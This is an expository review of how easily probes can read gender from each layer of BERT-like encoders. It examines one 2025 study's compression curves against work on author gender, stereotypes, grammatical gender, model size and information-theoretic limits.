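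These accounts are hard to reconcile for BERT-large, because its compression cannot be both high from the first layer and minimal in the lower layers unless the high values last for only a layer or two. For BERT-base, only the account that describes a rise with no earlier fall fits the reported lack of compression at the start. Gender is easiest to read near the top in all three accounts, so the late rise is better supported than the early fall.

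The paper also uses "abstract" inconsistently. In the two-phase interpretation, early layers abstract away from gender, which makes it harder to read. In the section on reducing bias, gender becomes more accessible in the final layers "as representations become more abstract". The paper thus uses abstraction to explain both the fall and the rise in how easily gender can be read. These explanations could both be right if the two passages refer to different kinds of abstraction, but the paper does not distinguish between them.

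The paper doesn't specify which vector the probe received. Knowing this might clear up some of the confusion, though neither the [CLS] vector nor mean pooling easily explains the results for both models. The [CLS] vector starts out with no information about the text, so if the probe received it, BERT-base's low start would be unsurprising. But BERT-large could then start high only if its first layer copied a lot of information about gender into that vector. With mean pooling, BERT-large's high start would be natural, but BERT-base's low start would need explaining.

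There is weak evidence that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used the [CLS] vector. Orgad and colleagues used it to obtain a value of 10.12 for RoBERTa-base, which is close to the top of the marked scale in Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's RoBERTa panel. But mean pooling with a different probe or different block sizes could give a similar value. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's paper links to a code repository, but the pooling method can't be determined from the text alone.

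The choice of vector also affects what it means for gender to become harder to read. The [CLS] vector is one of dozens, so gender could become harder to read from it while remaining easy to read from the others. It would be more surprising if gender became harder to read from the average, because the average includes every token, even the pronouns.

It would also help to see the missing curves for ALBERT and the small Jina model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report that both gave similar results, which they count as support for a consistent pattern. The small Jina model has only four layers, so its curve has just four points to show a fall almost to the top layer and then a rise. ALBERT would be a more informative test. In BERT, training could in principle produce some layers that make gender harder to read and others that make it easier, but ALBERT's layers can't specialise in this way because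 they all share the same weights. If ALBERT's compression also falls and then rises, the same calculation must have opposite effects on readability depending on the vectors it receives.

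## Pronoun, author or stereotype: which gender is measured, and whether the pattern recurs

The gender labels in the 2025 study record whether a biography calls its subject "she" or "he". Other researchers who probe language models for gender often measure something else, such as the gender of the person who wrote the text or the grammatical class of a noun. Their results help show whether the early fall and late rise are common, but these other kinds of gender may not follow the same pattern.

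### Four things called gender

The sentence "She is a surgeon and misses the sun" can be linked to gender in four ways:

- Gender of the person described: the word "she" states that the surgeon is a woman.
- Gender of the author: the writer could be a man describing a colleague. Nothing in the sentence says so, and a probe can only look for clues in the choice of words and phrasing.
- Stereotype: if the training texts mostly pair "surgeon" with "he", the word leans male, even though this surgeon is a woman.
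- Grammatical gender: English nouns have none, but "sun" is masculine in French (*le soleil*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*). This tells us nothing about any person.

The encoder's design gives a rough idea of where each kind of gender should be readable. The pronoun's gender should be readable at the input with mean pooling, but only in higher layers with the [CLS] vector.

Clues to the author's gender are weaker and spread over the whole text. Some are single words, which the input vectors already distinguish, but others depend on how words combine. The author's gender would therefore plausibly become gradually easier to detect in higher layers.

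By contrast, if the starting vector for "surgeon" leans male and the model uses the pronoun "she" from the context, this stereotype should weaken or reverse in higher layers.

Grammatical gender often shows in a noun's ending. For example, most Italian nouns that end in -o are masculine, and most that end in -a are feminine. A probe should therefore do fairly well on the lowest layers, and better once attention has added information from neighbouring words such as articles and adjectives.

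The biographies used by Zakizadeh and Pilehvar mix the first three kinds. A text labelled "she" also names or implies an occupation, which may carry a stereotype, and the person it describes may well have written it. The compression score can't separate these clues.

### The author's gender and age

Lauscher and colleagues' study is the closest comparison with the 2025 study. They probed every layer of six encoders (the base and large versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3) for the gender of a text's author. The main graph of the 2025 study also includes RoBERTa-base, so any difference between the two results for that model must come from the texts, the labels or the method.

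Lauscher and colleagues used about 5,300 product reviews from the website Trustpilot, whose users had stated their gender and age. They also drew 20,000 texts from each of four other sources: Facebook posts by members of Congress, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit posts, and posts on the fitness site Fitocracy. They tested age only on the reviews, using the probe to separate writers under 35 from those over 45. They left out the people in between to reduce errors near the boundary.

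Lauscher and colleagues used mean pooling without the special tokens and scored the probe with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They trained each probe five times from different random starting weights and reported the average and the spread.

The author's gender was much harder to predict than the gender of a person in a biography. With vectors from the last layer, RoBERTa-large reached an F1 of about 81 on posts by public figures and about 57 on the more formal posts by members of Congress. If we treat F1 as roughly the share of correct answers, a probe that is right 81% of the time and equally confident in every answer needs 0.7 bits per label. That is a compression of about 1.4, compared with 23 for the last layer of BERT in the 2025 study. With so little gender information to extract, any fall and rise across the layers would also be much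 smaller.

Lauscher and colleagues found that higher layers tended to do better, for example on age in the Trustpilot reviews and gender on Reddit. But the differences between layers were small compared with the spread across the five runs. DeBERTaV3-base often did better in its lower layers, such as on the posts by members of Congress.

As a control, they used the same method to predict whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Here the scores improved far more from the lower to the higher layers, so the method can detect a strong trend. They conclude that knowledge about authors is much less concentrated in particular layers.

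Lauscher and colleagues also probed three multilingual encoders on the same English texts. The author's gender and age were easier to detect in the higher layers of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, while the multilingual version of DeBERTaV3-base showed the opposite trend. They take this as a further sign that the training method matters. But DeBERTaV3 differs from RoBERTa in more than its training task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that task.

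Their discussion mentions no dip near the top of any model. They show the results for each layer only as graphs, and a shallow dip would be hard to tell from noise given the spread. They also report no random-weight baseline, so their results can't show whether any trained layer scores below its untrained copy, the pattern Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found.

In RoBERTa, the gender of a person described in a biography becomes harder to read across the layers and then easier. If this happened to all information about gender, the author's gender should follow the same course, but Lauscher and colleagues report only a weak upward tendency. The fall and rise may come from explicit words such as "she", which are common in biographies but rarely reveal who wrote a product review. The comparison can't confirm this, because the studies used different texts and scores, and possibly different vectors.

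### Speakers with five gender identities

Lauscher and colleagues had only two gender labels. In *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024) applied the same method to transcripts of YouTube videos by 168 people, using five labels: trans woman, trans man, cis woman, cis man and non-binary ("cis" people identify with the gender assigned to them at birth). They took the labels from Wikidata, a public database, and used equal numbers of text segments from each group.

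RoBERTa-large reached an F1 of 81 on cis men and cis women alone, the same as on the easiest Facebook texts. With all five groups, guessing would score 20, and almost all the models exceeded 50. Cis women and non-binary people were the hardest to identify.

Knupleš and colleagues tested whether the probe was recognising individual speakers instead of gender identities. They masked words that were unusually typical of one speaker, about 14% of all tokens, and F1 dropped by around 5 points. This suggests that the probe relied only partly on such words. But the trans men's transcripts came from six people, and the paper doesn't mention keeping speakers in the training data out of the test data. The probe may therefore have learned other habits of these few speakers.

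The study used only the last hidden layer, so it has no curve across layers to compare with the 2025 result. It shows that a probe can recover more than a binary label from the same family of encoders.

Its codelengths can't be converted to compression values for comparison either. Knupleš and colleagues report a codelength of 298 for RoBERTa-large on cis men and cis women. The training set for these two groups had about 10,400 segments. A probe that gets 19% of them wrong needs at least 1 bit per mistake, or nearly 2,000 bits in total. The reported figure must be on a different scale, perhaps a sum of averages over batches of texts.

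### When a stereotype outweighs the sentence

In a biography of a female plumber, "she" indicates a woman, but "plumber" may suggest a man. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (*Is She Even Relevant?*, 2026) tested which of these clues shapes the vector for the profession. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words.

They first trained a linear classifier to tell male words from female ones using a single word's vector from the last layer. The training data included up to 200 occurrences of each word in pairs such as *koning* and *koningin* (king and queen). By the later stages of the model's training, the classifier was right more than 92% of the time on words it had not seen.

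Klein and colleagues then built 5,148 short sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber"). For each one, they took the last-layer vector of the profession and checked whether the classifier assigned it the same gender as the subject of the sentence. They used labour statistics to classify professions as stereotypically male or female.

| Sentences | Share placed on the correct side |
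|---|---|
| All that fit the stereotype | 82.5% |
| All that contradict it | 43.7% |
| Man in a stereotypically female profession | 40% |
| Woman in a stereotypically male profession, with a female ending on the noun | 83% |
| Woman in a stereotypically male profession, no female ending | 9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so 9% means the vector for "plumber" almost always stayed on the male side, even though the subject was a woman. Female endings, as in *directrice* for a female director, made a large difference. The classifier therefore responded much more to the form of the word than to the rest of the sentence.

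Part of this comes from Dutch, in which unmarked profession names were historically male and now also serve as general terms. The model may therefore have learned the unmarked form as male for grammatical as well as social reasons. That can't be the whole explanation, because men in stereotypically female professions also landed on the wrong side 60% of the time. The model is also small by current standards and was trained on less than 1% as many words as the original BERT. A better-trained model might use the context more.

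The classifier measures only one direction in the vector, learned mostly from words like "king" and "queen". The information that this plumber is a woman could be in the same vector in a different form, or in the vector for "woman". A probe that receives the average of all the vectors in the sentence could therefore identify the person's gender correctly even if the classifier scores the profession's vector as male. So high compression on biographies can occur alongside strong stereotypes in the vectors of individual words.

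Because Klein and colleagues used only the last layer, they can't say whether the context had more influence in lower layers. They recommend a study across layers as a next step, partly to separate the effect of word endings from that of stereotypes. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Liang and colleagues, who removed a gender direction from different layers of BERT and found the strongest effect in layers 7 to 10. This suggests that the upper middle layers matter for biased behaviour, but the experiment didn't measure how easily a probe can detect gender there.

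### A name in a prompt to Llama

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model that generates text from left to right. They collected 1,034 versions of requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, then told the model to sign off with a name common among either women or men. They tested whether a linear probe could predict from the average of the token vectors whether the name was a woman's or a man's.

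The probe's accuracy was about 50% at layer 0, no better than chance. Accuracy peaked at 71.7% at layer 5 of 28 and stayed between 61% and 68% for most of the later layers. This is close to the reverse of the 2025 pattern, in which gender is easiest to detect at the end of the network.

Van Koevering and Field also had GPT-4 rewrite the requests in two styles, one with features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe" and "we", and one with features associated with men. A probe told the styles apart with 96.2% accuracy at layer 1 and 98.8% at layer 5, and its accuracy stayed above 96% through the top layer. These scores are far higher than those Lauscher and colleagues reported for real authors, probably because GPT-4 applied the differences much more consistently than people do.

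The chance result at layer 0 is odd for both tests. The average of the starting vectors includes those for the name and words like "maybe", so a linear probe should be able to learn something from it. The starting vectors may be so small in scale that a standard probe, which penalises large weights, can't use them. If so, the steep rise in the lowest layers comes from the probe, not the model, but the decline after layer 5 is unaffected.

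The Llama result shows that not all language models have a late peak, but it is weak evidence about encoders. Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, Llama is trained to predict the next token. The inputs also differ, since a name in a sign-off instruction is a single clue in a longer request, whereas a biography may repeat "she" in every sentence.

### Grammatical gender

Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured grammatical gender at every layer of multilingual BERT. This encoder is closely related to BERT-base, has 12 layers and was trained on texts in 104 languages. They used 5,151 nouns each from Arabic, Danish, German, Greek, Italian and Russian, and 555 from Beja, a language of northeast Africa that is not among the 104.

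For each noun, they used its own vector at the input and at all 12 layers, and trained a linear probe to predict the noun's gender. Their score is called usable information:

I = H₀ − H

H₀ is the average uncertainty about gender given only how common each gender is, and H is the trained probe's average loss. Compression divides two such quantities instead of subtracting them, which makes late improvements look larger. Usable information also leaves out the extra loss from learning with few examples, which the online code includes.

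Schröter and Basirat found that usable information increased from the input, peaked between layers 9 and 11, and fell slightly at layer 12. The pattern was the same when they trained the probe on one language and tested it on another, except that scores for training on German and testing on Beja dropped after layer 6. Even in Italian, where the ending usually shows the gender, the average was 0.88 in the upper layers and 0.82 in the lower ones, out of a maximum of about 1.

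This curve has no early fall, and it peaks before the last layer. Multilingual BERT has the same design and training tasks as BERT-base, so these alone don't make every kind of gender information fall early and rise late. But most nouns refer to things, not people, and the probe received the vector of the noun itself. Information can become easier to read from one word's vector while becoming harder to read from the [CLS] vector or the average of a whole text.

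### Age, race and newer encoders

Evidence on age in encoders comes mainly from the Trustpilot reviews, where higher layers tended to predict age slightly better. No study appears to have published layer-by-layer probe results for race in an encoder like BERT. The available results on race come from models that generate text, and none measures quite the same thing.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, probed every layer of three such models for a simulated user's age, gender, race and socio-economic status. The users introduced themselves with lines such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old". After each introduction, the researchers added "I think the age of this user is" or the equivalent for another attribute, and probed the model's vectors for that text. With such explicit statements, accuracy reached 100% before the upper half of the layers in all three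 models, so it can't show whether the attributes became even easier to learn near the top.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked at race and ethnicity in statements about minority groups. A linear probe on the average of the final-layer vectors identified which of four groups a statement was about with roughly 75% accuracy. They trained this probe only on the final layer, so this study also doesn't show how accuracy changes across layers.

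The closest parallel to the 2025 pattern comes from dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares sentences in standard American English with versions in other dialects, including African American English. At every layer, the researchers averaged the token vectors and measured how similar the two versions were. Similarity was low at the input, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output, so by this measure the versions were easiest to tell apart near the input and output.

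Sentences altered in other ways, including with random noise, followed similar curves, so the pattern may not reflect a fall and rise in information about dialect, which is often associated with race. The curves are probably similar because the middle layers represent the two versions of a sentence as meaning nearly the same thing, and the top layers then prepare to predict different next words. If so, the pattern isn't specific to sensitive attributes. High similarity also doesn't prove that a probe would fail, because a small but consistent difference can be easy to learn.

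Newer encoders are largely untested for gender. ModernBERT (2024) and EuroBERT (2025) update the BERT design, but no layer-by-layer results on gender appear to have been published for either. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compares the layers of 25 models, including some built to produce sentence vectors, but none of its 13 datasets has labels for demographic groups. Jina Embeddings, tested in the 2025 study, seems to be the only recent embedding model with published layer-by-layer results on gender.

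### How the studies compare

None of the other gender curves has the shape that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe. But no other study in the table measured the gender of a person described in a text at every layer of an encoder, so these results are not failed replications. A direct test would probe RoBERTa-base for the gender of both the author and the person described, using the same texts, vectors and score. If only the curve for the person described fell and rose, the pattern would be specific to explicit words about gender, not true of gender in general.

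| Study | What the labels or comparisons capture | Vector used | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | gender of the person described | not specified | falls until near the top, then rises to its highest point at the last layer |
| Lauscher and colleagues | author's gender and age | average without special tokens | slight tendency to rise; often higher in the lower layers of DeBERTaV3-base |
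| Knupleš and colleagues | speaker's gender identity, five groups | average without special tokens | last layer only |
| Klein and colleagues | stereotype against stated gender | the profession's own vector | last layer only |
| Van Koevering and Field | gender associated with a name | average of all tokens | peaks at layer 5 of 28, then lower |
| Schröter and Basirat | grammatical gender | the noun's own vector | rises to a peak at layers 9–11 of 12, then slips |
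| Neplenbroek and colleagues | user's stated age, gender, race and status | vectors after an added sentence | reaches 100% accuracy before the upper half |
| Hu and colleagues | race or ethnicity of the group mentioned | average of all tokens | last layer only |
| *The Dialect Tax* | dialect, by similarity instead of a probe | average of all tokens | versions differ at the input, converge in the middle, differ again near the output |

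## Model size

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that larger encoders tend to store more gender information than smaller ones. Size could affect how readable gender is at the first and last layers, and which layer it is least readable at. They publish layer-by-layer curves at two sizes only for BERT. Gender readability differs greatly between BERT-base and BERT-large at the first layer but hardly at all at the last.

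### The first layer

Gender has high compression from the first layer of BERT-large but none in the initial layers of BERT-base. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar present this as a general difference between larger and smaller models, but BERT-large is the only large model whose curve they show.

The paper doesn't give the first-layer values. If first-layer compression were only 5 in BERT-large (the lowest value marked on the graph's axis) and 1 in BERT-base, the probe would need 0.2 bits per label for BERT-large and 1 bit for BERT-base. That gap would be much bigger than any the paper reports between the two models' last layers.

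It isn't obvious why size would cause this. At the first layer, both models have applied only one round of attention, so BERT-large's 12 extra layers have not yet processed the text. Its first layer is somewhat bigger, with vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 768 and 16 parallel attention calculations instead of 12. The extra layers could still have an indirect effect, because training adjusts the first layer to suit the layers above it.

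The untrained copies could help separate these explanations. If the untrained BERT-large also starts high and the untrained BERT-base starts low, the cause is the models' design rather than what they learned. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar plot both copies but don't discuss their first layers.

### The low point

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar write that the low point is typically close to the final layers but do not give layer numbers. Readers have to estimate its position from a graph whose axis marks every second layer of BERT-base and every fourth layer of BERT-large.

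There are several ways to compare layer positions in models of different depths. Suppose gender is hardest to read at layer 10 of BERT-base, which is 83% of the way up. The table shows where gender would be hardest to read in BERT-large if one feature of that position stayed the same.

| What stays the same | Low point in BERT-large | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Layer number | layer 10 of 24 | 42% |
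| Share of depth | layer 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Distance from the top | layer 22 of 24 | 92% |

Layer 10 of BERT-large is not close to its final layers, so if the paper's description holds for both models, the low point moves to a higher layer as a model gets deeper. The description fits layers 20 and 22 equally well, and the graph may not show which is correct. Misreading the low point's position in BERT-base by one layer changes its relative depth by 8 percentage points, which equals the difference between the last two rows.

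A developer who wanted to change only the layers where gender becomes easier to read would need to know whether this rise always takes two layers or a fixed share of the model's depth. If it takes a fixed share, the developer would have to edit four layers of BERT-large instead of two.

### The last layer

At the last layer, compression is 23.47 for BERT-base and 23.08 for BERT-large, so gender is slightly easier to read from the smaller model, the opposite of what Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude. The probe uses about 0.0426 bits per label for BERT-base and 0.0433 for BERT-large. This difference is tiny, about 285 bits out of 17,000 over all 396,347 biographies.

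Changes to training had much larger effects than model size. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tried to reduce bias in BERT-base by training it further with more dropout. This raised compression to 24.63, a change three times as large as the gap between BERT-base and BERT-large. They also tested a version of BERT-large trained on text with altered gendered words (counterfactual data augmentation). Its compression was 11.98, and the change in bits per label was more than 50 times the gap between the two sizes.

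RoBERTa-base is about as large as BERT-base, but its last layer reaches a compression of only about 10, or 0.1 bits per label. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that RoBERTa's architecture inherently encodes less gender information, but RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and differs only in vocabulary and training. RoBERTa was trained without next-sentence prediction, which could explain part of the gap if the probe used the [CLS] vector.

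The paper's conclusion about model size fits the first layer better than the last. The paper also presents this conclusion as consistent with its results on three bias benchmarks, but only one of them supports it.

| Benchmark | Ideal score | BERT-base | BERT-large | Less biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 58.02 | 55.34 | BERT-large |
| StereoSet | 100 | 62.02 | 63.99 | BERT-large |
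| DiFair | 100 | 63.91 | 58.70 | BERT-base |

### Size and stereotyped answers

Larger models can rely more on stereotypes even if gender is no easier to read from their vectors. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) compared different sizes of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, which combines an encoder with a text generator.

One test had RoBERTa and T5 models fill in the missing first word of sentences such as "___ worked as a nurse". It measured how strongly each model preferred the pronoun that matched the occupation's majority gender in US labour statistics. The average preference grew with model size in both families.

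The other test used Winogender, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people, such as an engineer and a client. The sentences come in pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender. A model makes a gender error if its answer changes with the pronoun. Larger models made fewer of these errors, but their errors were more often stereotypical, such as failing to link "she" to the engineer. Stereotypical gender errors made up 17% of all errors in DeBERTa-base, 29% in the large version and 41% in the extra-large one. In RoBERTa, they rose from 11% to 21%.

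A larger model may thus follow pronouns better and also associate occupations more strongly with gender. Compression on biographies can't separate these effects, because both make the label easier to predict. Tal and colleagues also fine-tuned the models before the Winogender test, so those results don't describe the pretrained vectors alone.

### The author's gender in models of different sizes

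Lauscher and colleagues compared the last layers of eight encoders in their study of authors' gender and age. Four were versions of DeBERTaV3, and some pairs of these differ mainly in depth or mainly in width.

| DeBERTaV3 version | Layers | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|
| xsmall | 12 | 384 |
| small | 6 | 768 |
| base | 12 | 768 |
| large | 24 | 1,024 |

The small and base versions have vectors of the same width, so comparing them shows the effect of depth. The xsmall and base versions have the same depth but different widths. Lauscher and colleagues show these results only in a graph and mostly discuss differences between model families. In their results, authors' gender and age were about as easy to recover from RoBERTa-large as from DeBERTa-large, or easier, even though DeBERTaV3 was much better at judging whether sentences were grammatical. Among models of similar size, then, better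 performance on grammar does not necessarily mean that more information about the author can be recovered.

Size may also affect which layers are most informative. Lauscher and colleagues report that the lower layers of DeBERTaV3-base often did better, but they don't report the same for the large version. Both versions use the same training task, so if the large version does lack this tendency, the task alone can't explain why the base version has it.

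### More training text

Lauscher and colleagues also tested how much training text a model needs before its vectors reveal a writer's gender and age. They used 12 models similar to RoBERTa, three for each of four amounts of training text from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also included the original RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words. The table gives the average gain in F1 at each step.

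| Words of training text | Gain in F1 points | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million | 2.61 | 6 layers become 12, and vectors grow from 512 numbers to 768 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 1.98 | same layers and width |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.30 | same layers and width |
| 1 billion to 30 billion | 8.56 | different training set-up and sources of text; one model instead of three |

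Only the two middle steps keep model size fixed, and together they add just 2.28 points for 100 times as much text. The first step increases both the amount of text and the model size, so their effects can't be separated.

Lauscher and colleagues conclude that the learning curve doesn't flatten, but this depends entirely on the last step. That step's gain is by far the largest, even allowing for its 30-fold increase in text instead of 10-fold. The kind of text may be part of the reason. The smaller models learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's training text also included news and other web pages, which are probably closer to the reviews and social media posts in the test. The averages apparently include the grammar task that served as a control. Scores on that task rose much more steeply, so the gains for gender and age alone may be smaller.

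More training text doesn't seem to have the same effect on how models encode the gender of a person being described. RoBERTa-base was trained on ten times as much text as BERT-base, but its compression on biographies is less than half of BERT-base's. These results are compatible because a model needs little text to learn the difference between "she" and "he" but may need a lot to learn subtle differences in how people write.

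### What changes along with size

BERT-large has twice as many layers as BERT-base and vectors that are a third wider, so comparing the two models can't show which difference matters.

A wider model also needs a larger probe. A linear probe for two labels has one weight for each number in the vector plus a constant, so it has 769 parameters for BERT-base and 1,025 for BERT-large. The wider vector gives the probe more ways to separate the labels but also more weights to learn from the first few examples, so compression could increase or decrease. Comparing each model with its untrained copy helps control for probe size, which is the same for both.

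BERT-base and BERT-large were trained on the same text, but comparisons across model families usually involve different training data as well as different sizes. Researchers typically use the one trained copy of each size that its developers released. Training more copies is expensive. Lauscher and colleagues estimate that RoBERTa-base cost about $610,000 to train, including trial runs, though they think their estimates are probably too high.

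Results from a single copy of an encoder can be misleading, because training starts from random weights and presents the texts in random order. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT-base that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the texts. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small network on its vectors to match pronouns with people in the Winogender sentences. The correlation between the gender bias in the answers for 60 occupations and the gender balance of those occupations in US statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies. Some of this spread came from training the small network, but much of it came from the encoders.

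Aribandi (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, likewise found that tests of BERT's internal vectors can give very different results when only details such as the random starting point change. Compression based on nearly 400,000 labels may vary less than a correlation across 60 occupations, but no study appears to have measured how much it varies between copies. Until one does, a difference as small as 23.47 versus 23.08 can't be attributed to size. The first-layer difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but this is also untested.

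### Cleaner comparisons

Existing models would allow a better test. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) uses BERT-base and three smaller versions of BERT introduced in *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019). BERT-Mini and BERT-Small both have 4 layers, but their vectors have 256 and 512 numbers, respectively. BERT-Medium has the same vector size as BERT-Small but 8 layers. Comparing these three models would separate the effects of vector size and depth, although the 2024 study measures bias, not how easily gender can be read from each layer.

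The Ettin models, from *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), cover a wider range. They include encoders of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on the same sources of text. The smallest has 7 layers and the two largest have 28. In a 28-layer model, the low point would fall at about layer 23 if it stayed 83% of the way up, or at layer 26 if it stayed two layers from the top, which is a wider gap than in BERT-large. The two largest models have the same depth but differ in width (1,024 and 1,792 numbers per vector).

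Weller and colleagues tested for gender bias by having the models fill in missing pronouns in Winogender sentences. Larger encoders tended to choose female pronouns more often, but the trend was irregular, and male pronouns remained overrepresented. No one appears to have published layer-by-layer results on gender for these models.

A full test would need several copies at every size. The closest existing example is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of text-generating models with ten copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the ratio of the models' codelength to that of untrained models on seven language tasks. On grammatical tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, the final ratios were similar at all sizes. On tasks that depend more on meaning, such as detecting sentiment, the ratio was 5 to 10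 percentage points lower for models above 100 million parameters, so the information was easier to read from them.

If this also holds for encoders, size might matter little for gender stated by a pronoun and more for gender that a probe must infer from context. But none of the seven tasks involved a person's gender, and the probe used a weighted mix of all the layers, so the results can't show where in the model a difference arises.

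## Lost, hidden or moved: what a fall in the probe score can mean

Compression can fall from one layer to the next for three reasons. The encoder may have lost information about gender, kept it in a form that the probe learns more slowly, or moved most of it to token vectors that the probe does not receive. Loss can explain very little of the fall that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report, because gender is easy to read again at the last layer.

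### Why a layer cannot regain what the encoder has lost

The data processing inequality is a basic result of information theory. It states that no calculation on a piece of data can increase the information the data holds about something else. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply it to probes. They measure information as mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

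I(G; V) = H(G) − H(G | V)

Here G is the gender label and V is a set of vectors. H(G) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the vectors, which is 1 bit if both labels are equally common. H(G | V) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Vₗ stands for the vectors of all tokens at layer l, the inequality becomes

I(G; Vₗ₊₁) ≤ I(G; Vₗ)

The encoder calculates each layer entirely from the one below. Anyone who has all the vectors of layer 9 can run layer 10 on them, so anything they could learn about the person from layer 10, they could already work out from layer 9.

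This limits how much gender information the encoder can have lost at the low point. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's expected loss is never smaller than the remaining uncertainty about the label. On the last layer of BERT-large, the probe's loss was about 0.043 bits per label, so the true uncertainty is at most that much there and at every lower layer. Even where gender was hardest to read, all the token vectors together must have determined almost every label.

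The data processing inequality applies to whole layers, but a single token's vector can gain information from other tokens. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, use this distinction to explain why a token's vector seems to lose information about the token's identity and later recover it. They note that an entire layer could not recover lost information, and suggest that the vector recovers it from the surrounding tokens.

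### How little a transformer loses

Pimentel and colleagues go further and argue that BERT loses no information. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different tokens or contexts. This assumption is mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, though it ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If the assumption is true, a sentence's vectors identify the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about gender as the text does.

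Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar claim for models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2. The distance between the vectors that a model gives two different texts is a very smooth function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing, for any pair of texts, weights that give the two texts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving two different texts the same vector, and training by gradient descent does not change this.

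The proof covers only the last token's vector, the one vector in these models that depends on the whole text. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer they checked. They then reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each from the vectors of a single GPT-2 layer, with every token correct.

The method recovers the text one token at a time, trying candidates for each token until one produces the observed vector. This works because later tokens cannot affect earlier vectors. In BERT, every vector above the input can depend on the whole text, so it would not work there. The proof does not cover encoders either, although its main steps might carry over.

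Different texts can have the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) finds that at each layer of a left-to-right model, either some pair of texts gets the same vector whatever the weights, or typical weights give every text a different vector. BERT's [CLS] vector at the input is an example of the first case because it is the same for all texts.

If these results extend to encoders, even a single [CLS] vector from a middle layer would in principle identify the whole biography, including its pronouns, but gender could still be hard to read from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for GPT-2, where there is only one correct text to recover but computing it efficiently is difficult. Two vectors can differ only slightly, or in a way that depends on the rest of the text, and a probe trained on labelled examples may learn little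 from such differences.

### Hidden information

Mutual information places no limit on the calculations used to extract an answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that does, called usable information. Schröter and Basirat used this kind of score for grammatical gender. Usable information depends on the set of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. If the set contains every possible predictor, it is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted set, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so a calculation can increase usable information. The paper's example is decryption, which adds no information to a message but lets a program that analyses ordinary language use the information already there.

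An encoder could hide gender from a linear probe in a similar way. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, a and b, each either 1 or −1. Their product is 1 for women and −1 for men, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Person | a | b | a × b | a + b | Size of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Woman | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Man | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

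A linear probe calculates a score w₁a + w₂b + c, where w₁, w₂ and c are numbers it learns. The average score is c for both women and men, whatever the weights, so the probe can do no better than guess. Compression is therefore about 1, even though a and b together determine gender exactly.

The next layer can make gender readable with two units of its feed-forward network. One outputs a + b when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −(a + b). Adding their outputs gives the last column of the table, which is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man. A linear probe learns this difference from a few examples, so compression rises sharply, but the layer still holds the same 1 bit of information about gender.

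Less extreme versions are more likely in practice. Gender might shift a vector in a consistent direction, but much less than occupation, style and length do. A linear probe could still learn the direction, but it would need more examples, so the early blocks of the online code would take more bits.

Pimentel and colleagues' own results include a case of hidden information. They predicted parts of speech in 11 languages from multilingual BERT's vectors, then did the same from fastText vectors, which ignore a word's context. Under their assumption, BERT's vector identifies the word, so it must hold at least as much information as the fastText vector. They trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data, but BERT still did better in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained per word with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel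 and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from limited data.

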